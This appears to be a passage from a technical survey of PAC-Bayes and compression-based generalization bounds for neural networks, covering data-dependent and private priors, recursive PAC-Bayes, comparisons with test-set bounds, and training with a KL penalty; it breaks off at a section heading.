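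In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) started from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights that others had trained. They trained it further on problems whose answers a program can check, and counted only the bits that describe the change from the original model.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes too much for this to work. Even LoRA, a common method that restricts the change to a low-rank matrix, gave vacuous bounds at its lowest rank. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a teacher with LoRA and used it to train a student whose update had far fewer adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The theorem holds for any training method, so the teacher adds nothing to the description length. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11%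 of the student's measured accuracy and exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9–51%.

The choice of starting point greatly affects the guarantee. Under the formula, an update of 6,000 bits would reduce the guaranteed accuracy on the 456,285 mathematics problems by about 0.08. Describing all 4 billion weights at four bits each would take 16 billion bits and reduce it by more than 100.

It is hard to confirm that the original model is independent of the fine-tuning problems, because the mathematics problems come from NuminaMath, a public collection from 2024, and a newer model's pretraining data may include some of them.

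### A prior over data sources

Vashishtha proposes putting the prior on the source of the data instead of on the weights. The proposal uses a *Dirichlet process*, a probability distribution whose draws are probability distributions. Drawing a random source from the process and training a network on it gives random weights, and the distribution of those weights is the prior over weights. The posterior comes from the same procedure after the real examples have updated the process.

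Processing two random inputs in the same way cannot increase the KL divergence between their distributions. The divergence between the two weight distributions is therefore at most that between the two Dirichlet processes, and this limit does not depend on the size of the network. Vashishtha assumes independent examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and a deterministic learning algorithm that satisfies a mild regularity condition. To get a number, he divides the data space into cells without using the labels, then uses the number of examples in each cell to compute the divergence. With 256 cells, the bounds on the error rate for six MNIST networks ranged from 8.8% to 16.1%.

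The proof has a gap because it requires the full divergence between the two processes but uses the divergence computed after sorting the data into cells. Sorting is a form of processing, so it can lower the divergence but never raise it. The computed value may therefore be smaller than the divergence between the distributions of weights, which the PAC-Bayes theorem requires. If one cell contains all the data, the value is zero for every learning algorithm. As the cells get finer, the value grows without limit, so the full divergence gives no bound.

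The experiments show the same problem. In all six cases, the bound is the training error plus a penalty of 8.7 percentage points. The counts ignore the labels, so the penalty would be the same for a network that had memorised randomly assigned digits, even though it would get 90% of new images wrong. The results therefore do not show that a fixed prior can give tight bounds for these networks.

### The best prior that uses no training data

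There is a limit to what any fixed prior can achieve. Let Q_S be the posterior that a given learning algorithm produces from a training set S, and let P* be the average of Q_S over all the training sets that the source could produce. For any other prior P,

ln(Q_S/P) = ln(Q_S/P*) + ln(P*/P)

Now average both sides over weights drawn from Q_S, and then over training sets. The last term does not involve S except through the weights, whose overall distribution is P*. The result is

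E[KL(Q_S‖P)] = E[KL(Q_S‖P*)] + KL(P*‖P)

The last term is zero only if P equals P*, so P* gives the smallest expected divergence. P* is called the *oracle prior* because computing it requires knowing the source. The remaining divergence, E[KL(Q_S‖P*)], is the *mutual information* between the weights and the training set, I(W; S). It measures how much someone who already knows the source and the algorithm would learn about the weights from seeing the training set. In 2003, Langford and Blum first proposed choosing the prior to minimise the expected bound.

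The oracle prior removes the part of the distance that is predictable from the source, but not the part that varies between training sets. In the example with a million weights, suppose each weight's mean varies independently between training sets with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the posterior still adds noise of 0.1. The mutual information is then ½ ln(1 + 0.03²/0.1²) = 0.043 nats per weight, or about 43,000 nats in total, which is hardly better than the original 45,000. If the standard deviation of the means were only 0.003, the total would be 450 nats and the limit on the gap would be 0.06.

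This limit applies to any code fixed in advance, however well designed. The universal codes in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* are priors chosen without data, so for a given algorithm and source, their expected divergence cannot fall below I(W; S).

### When a data-dependent prior beats the oracle

Dziugaite and colleagues proved that a prior which uses some of the training examples can give a tighter bound than the oracle prior. In their set-up, the learning algorithm trains on all n examples, the prior may depend on m of them, and the bound is computed on only the other n − m. The best such prior is the average posterior over all training sets that contain the same m examples. The expected divergence of the posterior from this prior is the conditional mutual information I(W; S | S_m), which measures how much information the remaining examples give about the weights once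 the first m are known.

They worked with a linear form of the bound, which has a parameter β between 0 and 1:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/β + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2β(1 − β)n)

Comparing the expected value of this bound for the two priors shows that the data-dependent prior is better when

I(W; S)/n − I(W; S | S_m)/(n − m) > 2(1 − β)B + (ln(1/δ)/n) · m/(n − m)

The left-hand side is the reduction in information per example. B is the expected error rate on the n − m remaining examples minus the expected error rate on all n, and it is zero if the analyst picks the m examples at random. The last term accounts for the m examples lost from the bound and is usually small. For 60,000 examples split in half, with δ = 0.05, it is 0.00005.

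The condition is easier to interpret after splitting the total information into I(W; S_m) + I(W; S | S_m). The left-hand side is then positive exactly when

I(W; S_m)/m > I(W; S)/n

so the m examples must reveal more about the final weights, per example, than the training set does on average. If every example had the same influence and the information simply added up, giving some of them to the prior would bring no benefit. A data-dependent prior helps when some examples have much more influence than others and the analyst knows which ones.

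Dziugaite and colleagues constructed a problem with 100 training examples in which this happens. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the label and many more that contain only noise. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and goes through the examples once. At example t, it adds to the weights the input multiplied by its label (+1 or −1) and by a step size of 1/t. Adding random noise to the final weights gives a posterior. With the oracle prior, which uses complete knowledge of the source, the expected linear bound is above 1 even for the best β, and is therefore vacuous. When the prior may depend on the first 24 examples, the expected bound is about 0.15.

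The reason is that the step size shrinks. The second example's step is half the size of the first's, and the tenth's is a tenth. The variance that an example's noise adds to the weights is proportional to the square of its step size, so the first example accounts for 61% of this variance and the first 24 for 98%. Someone who knows those 24 examples can predict the final weights closely and still has 76 examples left for the bound.

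### Do early examples matter as much in neural networks?

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of data. No formula gives the distribution of the final weights, so Dziugaite and colleagues approximated the best prior with a second training run. The main run used the whole training set, and its final weights became the mean of the posterior. The second run used only the first part of the data, and its final weights became the mean of the prior. Both runs started from the same initial weights and processed the same examples in the same order until the second run had finished its part of the data. The prior may depend on the initial weights and the order of the examples because both are chosen at random, independently of the data.

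The larger the second run's share of the training data, the more closely its weights matched those of the main run. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that most of the variability in the final weights arises early in training. They also measured the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by the number of remaining examples. This ratio determines the bound when the variances are fixed. On MNIST, the best share, where the ratio was smallest, was more than 20% for a fully connected network but less than 10% for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

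They also estimated how much knowing the source would help, by continuing the second run on fresh examples from that source in place of the withheld ones. This brought the prior closer to the posterior when the share was small, but made almost no difference once the share reached 40%.

The best bound on the MNIST error rate was about 11%, compared with 46% for Zhou and colleagues. The bound became looser when the main run continued to a lower training error, which suggests that later training also moves the weights in ways the prior does not predict. Giving every weight its own ideal prior variance hardly improved the best results, so the remaining difficulty was mostly in predicting the means.

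In a separate experiment, Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks to minimise the bound directly. For the fully connected MNIST network, learning the prior on 70% of the data reduced the bound from 0.303 to 0.031 and the test error from 0.116 to 0.022. They also trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The best ResNet-20 result had an error of about 0.20 and a bound of about 0.23, while ordinary training without data augmentation gave an error of about 0.16.

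The improvement in these experiments continued until the prior used about 90% of the data. For CIFAR-10, this leaves 5,000 of the 50,000 training examples for computing the bound. With an error rate of 0.20 on those 5,000, McAllester's form of the bound gives 0.23 even if the KL divergence is zero. The posterior had therefore barely moved from the prior, and the guarantee was close to an ordinary test-set bound for a network trained on the other 90%.

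### A simple task that defeats fixed priors

Livni and Moran (2020) proved in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that fixed priors can fail even on a very easy task. The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to N, and the label is 1 if the number is above an unknown threshold and 0 otherwise. A learner can set its threshold at the largest number it has seen labelled 0. With 100 examples, its error rate is below 3% with at least 95% probability, however large N is.

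Their theorem covers every learning rule for this task, including randomised ones. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) states that, as a consequence, no learning rule for thresholds on the natural numbers satisfies a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound. For any training set size, if N is large enough, every rule that learns the task has some source for which the KL divergence is too large to give a useful bound.

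A uniform prior shows part of the difficulty. Suppose that N is 10^100 and all the examples lie within a stretch of 1,000 consecutive numbers around the threshold. A posterior confined to that stretch has a divergence of at least ln(10^97) = 223 nats from the uniform prior, which makes McAllester's form vacuous for 100 examples. A prior that favoured the right stretch would avoid this divergence, but the theorem also covers priors chosen with full knowledge of the source, including the oracle prior.

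*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* extends the conclusion to every class of models with infinite *Littlestone dimension*, a measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that predicts labels one at a time. These classes contain threshold problems of every size.

This worst-case result shows that each learning rule has at least one bad source, but it does not imply that photographs or text are such sources. The bounds for language models show that fixed priors can work on real data. The theorem also does not rule out priors that depend on part of the training set. A learner can fit a threshold to half of the examples and use it as both prior and posterior. The KL divergence is then zero, and the other half gives a valid bound for any N.

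## How can a prior use training data and leave the guarantee valid?

The threshold learner can use one distribution as both prior and posterior because it computes the bound on examples it did not use for fitting. If it used the same examples for fitting and for the bound, the guarantee would fail, as it did for the 1,000 guessing rules.

A network can memorise the 60,000 MNIST training images with randomly assigned digits. Its training error is then zero, but it gets 90% of new images wrong. If an analyst sets the prior equal to the posterior after training, the KL divergence is zero, and the Seeger–Maurer form gives ln(2√n/δ)/n = 9.2/60,000, which would limit the population risk to 0.00015. The same calculation applies to any model that fits its training set.

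The proof requires the average of exp(n · kl(r‖R)) over all training sets to be at most 2√n, or 490. The memorising network has r = 0 and R = 0.9 on every training set, so the average is 10^60,000.

A valid method must either keep the prior independent of the examples in the bound or add a term that covers the dependence. (Bounds for representations replace independence with a symmetry condition.)

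### Choosing among priors fixed in advance

An analyst breaks the condition less visibly by training a network and then picking the prior's standard deviation to minimise the KL divergence. This choice can greatly reduce the divergence. Suppose a posterior over a million weights has a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight and a mean at a distance of 30 from the prior's mean. The divergence is 1.8 million nats if the prior's standard deviation is 1, but 43,000 nats at the best value, 0.104.

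A union bound lets the analyst use the data to choose among priors fixed in advance. Before seeing the data, the analyst lists candidate priors P₁, P₂, … and gives each a share pᵢ of the failure probability δ, which adds ln(1/pᵢ) to the divergence for Pᵢ. The analyst may then use whichever bound is lowest. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) notes that a single prior mixing the candidates gives the same kind of bound. In coding terms, the sender first states which code the rest of the message uses.

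Choosing from a grid of 10,000 standard deviations between 0.001 and 1, spaced by equal ratios, adds only 9.2 nats to the bound's complexity term. In the example, one of them gives a divergence within a nat of the lowest possible. Hinton and van Camp could have accounted for their adjusted prior in this way, since they adjusted only a few values. The alternative is to fix the variance before training, as *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) does in a bound for a learned optimisation method. That paper uses a finite grid only for another parameter of the bound.

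A grid does not help with the prior's means. Even two candidate values for each of a million means give 2^1,000,000 priors, and choosing one of them adds 693,000 nats to the bound's complexity term. Yet Dziugaite and colleagues found that most of the remaining difficulty lies in the means.

### Splitting the data

Ambroladze and colleagues (2007) proposed learning the prior from one part of the training set and computing the bound on the other. The theorem allows this because the prior has to be independent only of the examples used to evaluate the empirical risk (Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet, 2022, *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*). The Seeger–Maurer form then uses the size of the second part and the empirical risk on it, instead of the values for the whole training set.

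The posterior may depend on both parts, so training can still use every example. Giving half of the data to the prior halves the denominator, so it improves the guarantee only if it cuts the numerator by more than half or allows a posterior with a lower error.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off on six datasets. They trained a network on part of the data and centred the prior on its weights. They then trained the posterior from those weights on all the data and computed the bound on the part they had not used for the prior. The table gives their results for Spambase (4,601 e-mails) and Har (10,299 recordings of human movement in six classes).

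| Share of data for the prior | Spambase: test error | Spambase: bound | Har: test error | Har: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.406 | 0.485 | 0.758 | 0.789 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.213 | 0.063 | 0.072 |
| 25% | 0.133 | 0.197 | 0.036 | 0.042 |
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.127 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| 75% | 0.056 | 0.144 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| 90% | 0.062 | 0.182 | 0.018 | 0.037 |

Training the prior on even a tenth of the data makes a large difference to the bound. On Spambase, the bound is lowest when the prior uses half the data. When the prior uses 90%, the test error is about the same, but only 368 examples remain for computing the bound, instead of 1,840. On Har, the bound hardly changes between 50% and 90%.

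Splitting also helps when the new examples come from a different source. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, computed four bounds for networks that learn from labelled images of one kind and classify images of another. On a digit task and an X-ray task, all four bounds were vacuous with data-free priors, but splitting made some of them tight. They trained the prior for one pass over its share of the data and the posterior for five more passes over all the data. They chose the common standard deviation when evaluating the bound, which requires a union bound over the values tried.

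The two parts can also swap roles. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) presents a certificate by Zantedeschi and colleagues (2021) that uses each part of the data to build a prior and the other part to evaluate the corresponding posterior. The theorem bounds the risk of any weighted combination of the two posteriors. Every example contributes to the bound, although each prior comes from only part of the data.

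### Differentially private priors

A prior can use the whole training set if no single example has much influence on it. *Differential privacy* makes this precise. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of every outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, proved that a prior P(S) chosen by such a procedure gives a valid bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

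kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P(S)) + ln(4√n/δ)) / n + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/2n)

The last two terms account for the prior's dependence on the training data. They come from an earlier result by Dwork and colleagues, which compares the actual prior with one chosen from an independent training set. Apart from a small probability β, any event is at most e^k times as likely with the actual prior as with the independent one, where k = ε²n/2 + ε√(n ln(2/β)/2). One such event is the bound failing, so dividing the permitted failure probability by e^k makes up for the extra risk. This adds k nats to the numerator.

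For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the privacy term is 7 nats if ε is 0.01, 336 nats if ε is 0.1, and about 30,000 nats if ε is 1. (A variant of the theorem in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) has a privacy term of about 2ε² instead.) The prior must therefore be very private, which limits how well it can fit the data. One way to get a private prior mean is to draw a weight vector at random with probability density proportional to exp(−τ × training loss). If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a single draw is 2τ/n-private. A larger τ concentrates the draws on weights that fit well, but it also raises ε, which reaches 1 at τ = 30,000 for 60,000 examples.

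Nobody can sample exactly from this distribution for a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise that approaches the distribution over time. They proved that a prior mean close enough to a private one still gives a valid bound, though the bound is looser by an amount that depends on the distance between the two means. They could not measure that distance in practice, so they assumed that the sampler had nearly converged when they computed their numerical bounds. None of the bounds fell below the measured error, but Dziugaite and Roy point out that loose bounds could hide a failure to converge.

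On MNIST they kept τ at 1,000 for the prior and raised it for the posterior. As the posterior's τ rose from 3,000 to 30,000 and then 100,000, the test error fell from 0.12 to 0.07 and 0.06, while the bound rose from 0.21 to 0.35 and 0.65. Choosing the network with the lowest bound would therefore have meant choosing the one with the highest test error. The bound rises partly because the KL divergence has no closed form here and is estimated by sampling, and that estimate becomes very loose at high τ.

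An older bound by Lever and colleagues (2013) gave 0.26 for the first network and was vacuous for the other two. It replaces the divergence with an upper limit that depends only on τ and the number of examples, so it must also hold for random labels. Once τ is high enough for the network to memorise random labels, the bound cannot be tight for real labels either. The private bound keeps the actual divergence, which can be smaller when the data are easy to learn.

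### Recursive PAC-Bayes

With an ordinary split, the examples that trained the prior affect the bound only through that prior, so it makes no other difference whether there were 50 of them or 50,000. Wu and colleagues devised Recursive PAC-Bayes to avoid losing this information.

Their method builds on an improvement to splitting by Mhammedi and colleagues (2019), who used the first part of the data to train a reference model h* as well as a prior. They wrote the posterior's risk as

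R(Q) = [R(Q) − R(h*)] + R(h*)

and bounded the two terms separately. The difference in brackets is the *excess loss*. If Q and h* mostly make mistakes on the same examples, it varies little from example to example, and a bound that takes the variance into account can be tight. The other term needs no KL divergence, because h* is a single model fixed before the second part of the data comes into use. Both terms, however, rely on the second part alone.

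Wu and colleagues put the previous posterior in place of h* and scale its risk down by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

R(Q_t) = [R(Q_t) − γR(Q_{t−1})] + γR(Q_{t−1})

The last term is the same kind of quantity as the left-hand side, so we can split it again in the same way. The procedure for a training set divided into parts S₁, …, S_T is as follows.

1. Choose a prior Q₀ without data and train Q₁ on S₁. Bound R(Q₁) with the Seeger–Maurer form on the whole training set. This is valid because Q₀ is independent of all the data, and a posterior is free to use only some of them.
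2. Train Q₂ on S₂ with Q₁ as its prior. Bound the excess R(Q₂) − γR(Q₁) on S₂ and all later parts, which are independent of Q₁.
3. Add γ times the bound on R(Q₁). The sum is a bound on R(Q₂).
4. Continue in the same way up to Q_T, giving each of the T bounds a failure probability of δ/T.

Ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds don't account for variance, so the excess loss needs a different bound. With γ = ½, the excess on one example is −½ if only the older model is wrong, 0 if neither is, ½ if both are, and 1 if only the newer model is. Wu and colleagues use kl to bound how often the excess is at least 0, at least ½, and equal to 1, then combine the three bounds.

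In a run that split MNIST into eight parts, the parts grew from 469 examples to 30,000. The KL divergence fell from about 1,800 nats at the second step to 18 at the last. The bound fell from 0.612 after the first step to 0.158 after the eighth. Of that final 0.158, 0.074 came from the last excess and the rest from half of the seventh bound. The loose first bound, halved seven times, contributed only 0.005.

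Wu and colleagues compared the method with three others on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The two methods with informed priors used half the data for the prior and half for the posterior.

| Method | MNIST: test error | MNIST: bound | Fashion-MNIST: test error | Fashion-MNIST: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed prior | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Informed prior | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
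| Informed prior with excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 steps | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 steps | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| Recursive, 8 steps | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

The informed prior tightened the bound on both datasets, but the test error rose, so a lower bound doesn't prove that a model is better. On MNIST, the difference between the bound and the training error shrank from 0.114 to 0.031, which outweighed a 0.034 rise in training error. Recursion improved both the bound and the test error, but only with enough steps. With two steps, the final bound still includes half of a bound based on an uninformed prior, and on both datasets it was looser than the bound for an informed prior with excess loss.

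These figures compare methods within one experimental set-up, and better results exist for MNIST. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached a test error of 0.027 and a bound of 0.030 with an ordinary split into halves. The bound of 0.408 in the table also comes from a split into halves, so the difference is presumably due to how the networks were trained. Nobody seems to have shown that recursion still helps when the prior is as good as the one behind the 0.030 bound.

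The decomposition applies to any loss whose averages exist, as Seldin notes in his textbook. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) states the recursive bound in this general form and uses it to certify reinforcement learning agents, where the loss is not a simple error rate.

### Certifying a model without explaining it

If the prior has used most of the data, the bound may be little more than a held-out test. Foong and colleagues point out that when the posterior equals the prior, the Seeger–Maurer form matches the Chernoff bound, a standard test-set bound, apart from an extra ln(2√n)/n term.

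Many trained posteriors come close to this case. In the Spambase experiment that used half of the data for the prior, the KL divergence was about 0.6 nats, and training the posterior lowered the test error only from 0.067 to 0.065. Bazinet and colleagues found a divergence of 4.7 nats for an MNIST network whose prior used 20% of the training data, and 1.6 nats for a CIFAR-10 network whose prior used 60% or 70%. They also compressed the changes made to a pretrained CIFAR-10 network. The best bound came from a change of about 0.03 kilobytes, which improved the network only marginally, if at all.

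Such a bound certifies that the network generalises but does not explain why. Nearly all the learning happened before the prior was fixed, and the divergence between posterior and prior measures only the learning that came afterwards. A held-out test would certify a network equally well whatever its size or training method.

Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a held-out bound cannot explain generalisation, but they argue that a data-dependent prior is different. In a held-out test, the model never uses the test examples, whereas the posterior does use the examples withheld from the prior. A small divergence between posterior and prior therefore means that those examples changed the distribution over weights very little. This measures how stable the learning algorithm is on this source, and a theory of generalisation could build on it. The theory would still have to explain why the examples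 given to the prior were enough to learn from.

This reply is stronger when the prior has used few examples. With a data-free prior, the error of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' MNIST network fell from 0.891 to 0.220, and the bound of 0.321 covers all of that learning. With a prior trained on 10% of the data, the bound fell to 0.082, but the prior's own error was already 0.076, and the posterior reduced it only to 0.075.

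Recursive PAC-Bayes partly avoids the problem because it starts from a data-free prior and includes the divergence from every step in its final bound. But the early steps, when the network learns most, have the least weight.

### Is a plain test set better?

Someone who only wants a certificate would choose between a PAC-Bayes bound and a test-set bound by which is tighter. A PAC-Bayes posterior can be trained on the same examples used to compute its bound, whereas a test-set bound requires examples held out from training. However, the PAC-Bayes bound includes the KL divergence and the logarithmic term. The test-set bound can also be tighter than the Chernoff bound, because the *binomial tail bound* gives the exact worst error rate compatible with the number of test mistakes. Foong and colleagues prove that no bound from the standard PAC-Bayes proof reduces to the binomial tail bound when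 the posterior equals the prior.

Evidence conflicts on which bound is tighter when data is scarce. Foong and colleagues found that the binomial bound was tighter in artificial tasks. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, found the opposite on four real datasets. They compared networks trained on all the data and certified by a PAC-Bayes bound with ordinary networks that had 10% of the data held back for testing. When they removed at least 75% of the data, the PAC-Bayes bounds were clearly tighter. With 2% of Spambase left, or 92 e-mails, the test-set bounds were between 0.7 and 0.8 and the PAC-Bayes bound was below 0.2. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the two studies used different datasets and training methods.

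The small test set probably explains much of that result. Ten per cent of 92 e-mails is nine, and at the confidence level they used, a network that classified all nine correctly would still have a binomial bound of 0.31. With 46 test e-mails and no mistakes, the bound would be 0.07, but the network would have fewer e-mails to train on. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report similar results when they held back 20%, but they did not try an even split. They did try several splits between 50% and 80% for the PAC-Bayes networks and kept the one with the best certificate, which requires a union bound.

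For a given prior, a PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once, so an analyst can compute it at several stages of training and keep the best. For the same comparison, a test-set bound would need a union bound over the models compared, or a separate validation set.

With more data, a plain held-out test did better in the 2026 experiments of Bazinet and colleagues. One of several ways they certified their surrogates, the simpler models that stand in for ordinary networks, was to train the surrogate on a random subset of the training data and test it on the rest.

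| How the surrogate was certified | MNIST: bound on the original network | CIFAR-10: bound on the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset, tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compression of a pretrained model | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes with a pretrained prior | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.50% | 5.84% |

Part of the PAC-Bayes figure comes from the surrogate method, not the PAC-Bayes bound. The bounds on the surrogates themselves were 2.28% and 14.04%, and the allowance for disagreement between surrogate and original added the rest. Random weights increased that disagreement.

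The surrogate method is useful when labels are scarce. The MNIST experiment used about 10,800 images to measure disagreement. If those images had labels and the original network misclassified 0.5% of them, a binomial test-set bound on its error would be about 0.7%.

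## What happens when the description length of the weights becomes part of the training loss?

The bounds so far have mostly served to certify networks after training. A description length in the training loss also affects which network comes out. Hinton and van Camp minimised the total code length of weights and errors, and Dziugaite and colleagues minimised a PAC-Bayes bound. Both methods look for the posterior Q with the lowest value of

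J(Q) = r(Q) + λ · KL(Q‖P) / n

where r(Q) is the average training loss under Q and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by n means that the penalty matters less as the training set grows.

### The ELBO and the linear PAC-Bayes bound

Both versions of this loss follow from the change-of-measure inequality in the PAC-Bayes proof. For any function f of the weights,

E_Q[f(w)] − KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln E_P[exp(f(w))]

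Let f(w) be the log probability that a network with weights w gives to all the training labels. The right-hand side is then the log of the labels' average probability under the prior, which Bayesian statisticians call the evidence. The left-hand side is the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO). Its negative, the total cross-entropy plus the KL divergence, is the message length in the bits-back scheme. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimise this sum and named the method Bayes by Backprop. Dividing the sum by n gives J(Q) with cross-entropy as the loss and λ = 1.

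Now let f(w) be tn(R(w) − r(w)) for some fixed t > 0. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the moment bound behind Hoeffding's inequality and then Markov's inequality show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (tn) + t/8

Only r(Q) and the divergence depend on Q, so minimising this bound means minimising J(Q) with λ = 1/t. The ELBO and the linear bound therefore differ only in the weight λ and in the loss.

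*Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the bound for losses without an upper limit, such as cross-entropy. It replaces 1/8 with a constant K that depends on how far the loss tends to fall below its expected value. At t = 1, the posterior that maximises the ELBO also minimises this bound, but the last term is then K however large the training set is. Making that term shrink requires a smaller t, and so a larger λ.

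With 60,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 nats and a loss between 0 and 1, the best t is 0.82, which makes λ about 1.2. Rescaling the loss has a larger effect on λ. To bound the cross-entropy, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues raise any predicted probability below a small value p_min to p_min. If p_min is 0.00001, the loss is at most 11.5 nats, and dividing by 11.5 brings it between 0 and 1. That division has the same effect on the minimum as multiplying λ by 11.5. λ is therefore about 14 on the ELBO's scale, so PAC-Bayes training keeps the posterior much closer to the prior than Bayesian training does.

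If Q is unrestricted, the best posterior is proportional to P(w) · exp(−n r(w)/λ). With cross-entropy loss and λ = 1, this is Bayes' rule. Clerico and colleagues note that such a distribution is usually extremely hard to compute or sample from. Most methods therefore give each weight its own independent Gaussian and train the means and standard deviations.

### One training step

Suppose a weight's prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and its posterior currently has mean μ and standard deviation σ. To keep σ positive, training adjusts ρ instead, where σ = ln(1 + e^ρ). A step in the style of Blundell and colleagues, with the bounded loss, goes as follows.

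1. Take a batch of training examples. For each weight, draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian and set w = μ + σε. If μ is 0.5, σ is 0.1 and ε is −0.7, then w is 0.43.
2. Run the network with these weights and compute the average bounded cross-entropy on the batch.
3. Use backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients in a network, to find the slope g of the loss with respect to each w.
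4. The gradient for the mean is g + λ(μ − m)/(ns²). The gradient for the standard deviation is gε + λ(σ/s² − 1/σ)/n, and multiplying it by 1/(1 + e^(−ρ)) gives the gradient for ρ.
5. Move μ and ρ a small distance against their gradients.

Each step uses the same slope g for both the mean and the standard deviation, so it needs only one ordinary backward pass. The penalty pulls the mean towards m, as weight decay does, and pushes the noise up towards the prior's. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their method as ordinary training with weight decay and injected noise, except that training also sets the strength of both.

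A simple case shows where the noise settles. If the training loss is a parabola in one weight, with second derivative h, the gradient for σ is zero on average when

1/σ² = 1/s² + nh/λ

With s = 1, n = 60,000 and h = 0.00165, σ settles at 0.1 when λ = 1 and at 0.35 when λ = 14. A weight that hardly affects the loss has h close to zero, so its noise rises to the prior's level and its description length falls to zero.

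### The sum over millions of weights

In a large network, the KL divergence can overwhelm the data term, because the divergence is a sum over all the weights and the data term is an average. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with two earlier bounds for unbounded losses. The bounds started above 5 nats and hardly fell during training, although a network with random weights has a test loss of only 2.30. Both bounds have a large K, which makes the best t small and the coefficient on the divergence large.

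Blundell and colleagues found a milder form of the problem on MNIST, even with λ = 1. The table compares test errors for networks of three sizes. Dropout, a common regulariser, switches off random units during training.

| Training method | 500,000 weights | 1.3 million weights | 2.4 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
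| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

With a Gaussian prior, the penalty did not help the smallest network and made the larger ones worse. A mixture of two zero-mean Gaussians, one wide and one very narrow, worked better. One likely reason is that a large network has many weights it does not need. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, each of these weights either adds a lot of noise to the network or takes about 6.4 nats to hold within 0.001 of zero. If half of the prior's probability is in a component with standard deviation 0.001, the same precision takes at most 0.7 nats.

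Most of the weights did turn out to be unnecessary. In the network with 2.4 million weights, Blundell and colleagues set to zero the weights whose means were smallest relative to their noise. Removing 75% of them left the test error at 1.24%, and removing 95% raised it only to 1.29%. (These figures come from the end of training, so they differ slightly from the table.)

Another remedy is to use fewer random variables. Independent Gaussians need two trained numbers per weight, or two million for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. The low-rank posterior of Toure and Stephens needs 60,000 for the same matrix at rank 15.

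The most common remedy is to multiply the KL term by a factor below one. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, call this tampering with the objective, because the training loss is then no longer a bound. The change does not invalidate a certificate, because the analyst can use the full KL term to compute the bound after training.

Blundell and colleagues kept the total penalty the same but spread it unevenly over the batches of each pass through the data. The first batch received about half of it, the second a quarter, and so on. They found that this worked well.

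### Noisy gradients

*Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* points out that evaluating such a bound once takes a pass over the whole training set with several draws from the posterior. This is too much computation to repeat at every training step, so training uses one batch and usually one draw. The gradient is then right on average but noisy, particularly for the standard deviations, because the sign of gε depends on the random number ε. In the example with h = 0.00165 and σ = 0.1, the average of gε is 0.000165. If the loss also has a slope of 0.001 at the mean, the random variation in gε is about six times that average.

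Averaging several draws reduces the noise but takes longer. Blundell and colleagues tried between one and ten draws per step. Each step took about twice as long as a step with dropout.

Deep networks can make the problem worse. Clerico and colleagues could not significantly reduce their training objective for a 15-layer network until they had trained the means as an ordinary network without noise.

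### An error rate without a slope

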